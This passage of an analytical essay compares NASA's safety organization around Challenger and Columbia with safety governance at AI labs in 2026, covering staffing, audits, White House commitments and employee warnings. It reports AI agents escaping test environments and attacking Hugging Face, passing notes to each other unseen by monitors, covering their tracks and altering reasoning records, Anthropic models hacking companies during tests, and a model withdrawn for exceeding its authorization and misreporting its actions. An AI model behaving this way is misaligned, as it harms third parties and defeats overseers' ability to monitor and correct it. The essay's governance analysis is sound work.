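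This time, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in its August 2003 report, safety staff had attended both the meetings where engineers analyzed the foam strike and meetings of the Mission Management Team. The Board described them as present but passive, because they went along with the analysis instead of questioning it. Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* recounts that engineers asked for images of the damage while Columbia was in orbit, and managers turned them down. When the most senior safety official at Headquarters was asked for an opinion on the images, he deferred to the program's managers.

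Including safety staff in decision meetings was therefore not enough, and neither was better record-keeping by itself. Managers knew the history of foam strikes well, and they took each safe return as further evidence that foam was harmless.

NASA never built an independent safety office, so Columbia isn't evidence that one would have failed. Vaughan reports the Board's finding that the new office lacked the authority the Rogers Commission had called for, and that the centers' safety staff still depended on the programs for money. She worked on the Board's staff, so its agreement with her ideas about normalization isn't independent support for them, but the facts about funding don't depend on her theory. On authority and money, the evidence from Columbia supports Barkett and colleagues, who want safety organizations outside the management chain responsible for releases.

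Like the evidence from Thiokol, the rejected request for images is a reason not to rely on integration alone. The engineers who asked for the images worked inside the program, but their managers still made the final decision.

Ball's argument is stronger on expertise. Safety staff who sit through meetings and accept other people's analysis are close to the formality he warned about. With a separate budget, they could have objected more easily, but they still wouldn't have known how foam damages a wing. Independence also has limits when funding is decided higher up. Vaughan points out that budget decisions by the White House and Congress undermined some of NASA's other reforms, and no reporting line inside NASA could have prevented that.

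The Board's recommendations addressed both weaknesses. It recommended giving the Headquarters safety office its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle program's safety staff, much as the Rogers Commission had wanted seventeen years earlier. It also recommended an independent technical authority, funded by Headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The authority would set technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly, analyze trends and have the sole power to grant waivers. In 1985, Marshall's booster project had controlled most of these decisions about its own joint. Under the Board's plan, Mulloy would have had to request each waiver from engineers who understood the joint and weren't responsible for keeping the shuttle on schedule.

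## How far AI labs resemble NASA in 1986

The Rogers Commission criticized the staffing of NASA's safety program, its reporting lines, the flow of information and the absence of safety staff from the launch decision. Much less is known about AI labs than about NASA on each of these points. Most of the evidence about the labs concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, and it comes from company documents, leaks and people who have resigned.

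### Staffing

Because the commissioners could question NASA's staff, they were able to work out that Headquarters gave shuttle safety about a third of one person's time. No outsider seems to have a comparable figure for an AI lab. Barkett and colleagues grant that the major developers employ "substantial safety teams", but give no numbers.

Computing power may matter as much as people, since a safety team can't test or monitor a large model without it. The Superalignment team complained that OpenAI refused it chips. OpenAI has since devoted a lot of computing power to at least one kind of safety work. It expanded its monitoring of models in training and testing after its models broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports OpenAI's estimate that the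 monitoring takes about 20 percent of the computing power used to run the models being watched.

NASA did the opposite before the Challenger accident, cutting safety staff as flights increased, but it also strengthened its safety work afterward. For the years before July 2026, the best evidence about OpenAI is still the Superalignment team's complaint.

### Reporting lines

Reporting lines are better documented, because many AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve of them for the research group SaferAI. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, based on risk-management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and quoted the passages that justified each score. Anthropic scored highest overall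 at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, meaning a unit that checks whether a company's risk controls work and reports to the board instead of to line management. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Anthropic got 75 percent, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25 percent each for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who had the final say or a veto over steps such as pausing development.

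These scores are based on companies' written commitments, not their conduct. A company could have a good audit unit that it never mentions, or promise one and ignore it. NASA's conduct diverged far from its written rules, which required the quality organization to approve every waiver of the O-ring launch constraint. That requirement would probably have earned a decent score.

The zeros are still informative, because the newness of the field doesn't explain them. A company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would score 75 percent, while the median company scored 20 percent. That gap was larger than in any other area Stelling and colleagues graded. Most companies therefore left out things that a competitor had already put in writing.

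Internal auditors could have caught some of the failures at Marshall without understanding the O-rings. They could have noticed that the booster project had imposed a launch constraint without telling Level II, or that someone had marked a problem closed before it was fixed. At an AI lab, an auditor could check whether monitoring was running during a test and whether managers had answered a written warning. Audit is much less useful when everyone follows inadequate rules, so it couldn't replace people who understand the models.

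Evidence about who actually holds authority inside a lab comes mainly from one New York Times account. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of that account, OpenAI employees said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. So security had a senior specialist, but it isn't known whether Stuckey could have delayed a test that Brockman wanted to run.

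### The White House deadlines

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business xAI signed an accord promising the US government some of what the frameworks lack. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that they agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to prevent hacking by the models, accept outside assessment, and have an independent board committee review progress. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding," but his administration announced no means of enforcement.

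In December the companies agreed to the following deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to convene an independent board committee that will review compliance.

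Most of these terms require only that something exist. On the December list, only the board committee has to be independent. The list doesn't specify whom the internal team reports to, who controls its budget or whether it can stop a release, so a company could meet the deadline with a safety office in the same organizational position as Marshall's. The September promise of empowered oversight staff is better, but it sets no standard for how much power is enough.

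The auditor will at least come from outside the company, but the company will do the hiring and there is no deadline for the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the arrangement a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter requirements, but her question is fair. After 1986, NASA also created the safety office the commissioners had asked for but didn't give it the authority they wanted it to have.

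### The flow of information

The findings about information fairly closely match what happened at OpenAI. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported from OpenAI's own account that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments before they breached Hugging Face. The agents had also passed notes to one another for months, and OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what they were doing, according to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*. At both NASA and OpenAI, small failures preceded the large one, but NASA had recorded its warning signs and never charted them, while OpenAI's monitoring missed some entirely.

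NASA's 1983 decision to narrow what Level III had to report has a looser parallel at AI companies. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies weakened commitments without clear justification when they revised their frameworks. Because the companies didn't explain each change, outsiders could not easily tell whether they were making sensible revisions or backing away from their commitments.

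NASA's forms carried an outdated label for the booster joint, which could mislead a manager. The safety tests that AI labs publish may pose a similar problem. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that these tests may not have reflected how the models were used, Gioino reports. Someone who relied on the results could think a model safer than it is.

But this parallel is weak. The O-ring label was wrong because it contradicted a decision NASA had already made, whereas Chan was inferring a mismatch from the recent incidents and hedged it with a "maybe".

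### Presence at the decision

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times, which saw the messages, reported that executives told the employees the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time (the story ran in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026). The employees said the company added no security protocols in response, according to a passage of the story quoted in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

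This is the closest known parallel at an AI lab to the night before Challenger's launch, because people raised a specific technical worry that conflicted with a schedule. Here the warning reached the top of the company, whereas at NASA neither Level I nor Level II heard about Thiokol's objection before liftoff. The warning also wasn't the first such complaint. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) dates internal concerns about the company's security practices to before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

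Yet OpenAI has also changed its plans for safety reasons. On August 18, 2026, it said it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* cites the July attack and tests suggesting that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI disclosed another escape in September and paused training again.

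The pauses are limited evidence that safety concerns carry weight, since two of the triggers were failures that had already happened, just as NASA stopped flying after Challenger. Some online commenters quoted by 刘 doubted the August explanation, pointing out that outsiders can't tell a pause for safety from a training run that is going badly.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because it came before the model's planned release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed in late September that it would not release the model, which had not quite met its safety standard. The model had been due to power ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the following month. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain,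 OpenAI's head of safety, explained the test results, in which the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within what it was authorized to do and at reporting what it had done. Nobody from NASA's safety offices had a comparable part in the decision to launch Challenger.

Days later David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic. In passages quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he praises his former colleagues' intentions but says OpenAI lacks the necessary care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". This sounds much like Vaughan's account of NASA, in which competent people went wrong without meaning harm. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. Robinson's complaint is compatible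 with the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, since a company can reject one bad model and still work too fast.

Constantin reports that, besides Robinson, staff at several leading labs had warned of catastrophic risks from AI in the preceding weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, and Altman had backed the plan. The managers at Marshall, by contrast, thought the joint was safe.

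The labs look more like the part of the Challenger story in which technical people objected and managers decided how much their objections counted. In 2026 OpenAI's managers acted on some objections and overrode others. The finding that safety staff were absent from the decision doesn't fit the labs as well, at least not OpenAI in September.

### What is different about AI labs

Unlike NASA's safety staff, who were silent, AI safety staff publish research, and several have explained publicly why they resigned. William Saunders, formerly of the Superalignment team, gave written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 2024. Such openness makes outsiders more likely to learn of a danger. But an employee who speaks out by resigning gives up any say in the next decision, and the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives weren't authorized to talk to the press.

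Many people on AI labs' safety teams develop methods for training, testing and monitoring models instead of checking other people's work, as NASA's safety staff did. A lab could therefore employ hundreds of safety researchers and still have hardly anyone checking what its other teams do. But people who build tests can produce their own evidence. NASA's safety staff had to rely on the booster group's numbers, while Jain could point to test results when OpenAI dropped a model.

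A shuttle launch was a single event with a countdown, so it was clear which meetings a safety officer should have attended. But AI companies release models often and use them internally before releasing them. Gioino reports that Chan also said models inside the labs haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing. OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's models were running without their usual monitoring when they hacked three companies during tests.

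Barkett and colleagues propose giving independent safety organizations the power to stop a release. That power would not have covered the July attack, which happened during an evaluation, before there was a release. A safety office would also have needed authority over how the company ran its tests.

AI faults are also harder to measure. Thiokol's engineers could take a joint apart and measure the erosion to a thousandth of an inch, but no comparable gauge exists for a model's tendency to deceive. AI agents may also hide evidence of their faults, which O-rings could not do. GovAI's Sam Manning said the agents in the July attack had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their reasoning, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review those records "super, super unreliable". The kind of trend chart that might have stopped the Challenger launch would therefore be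 harder to make and trust for an AI model.

The evidence about AI labs is also weaker. The Rogers Commission and the House Committee on Science and Technology took testimony from the people involved and examined internal documents. No public inquiry has done the same inside an AI lab, so for most companies, outsiders don't reliably know even basic facts, such as whether safety staff can stop a test. Litigation may reveal more. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, according to Duball, and lawyers in such a case can often demand internal records.

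Barkett and colleagues themselves concede that their framework comes from physical engineering, where faults are easier to see, and that AI researchers are much more aware of the risks than NASA or Boeing were. They also admit that they have no proof of drift, since resignations and revised policies might equally come from companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest that one way to tell is to check whether companies change their policies after new safety information or after moves by competitors.

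By that test, OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. It paused training and dropped a model in response to safety information, but earlier it had answered a warning about monitoring by citing the release date.

They reply that awareness of a risk doesn't prevent drift if the organization's structure stays the same, though they acknowledge that this is easier to assert than to verify. The Columbia accident partly supports it, since NASA's managers knew the lessons of Challenger about as well as anyone could and still came to treat foam strikes as normal. But NASA in 2003 didn't have safety staff who published their own findings and could take objections to the press, and nobody yet knows how much difference that makes.
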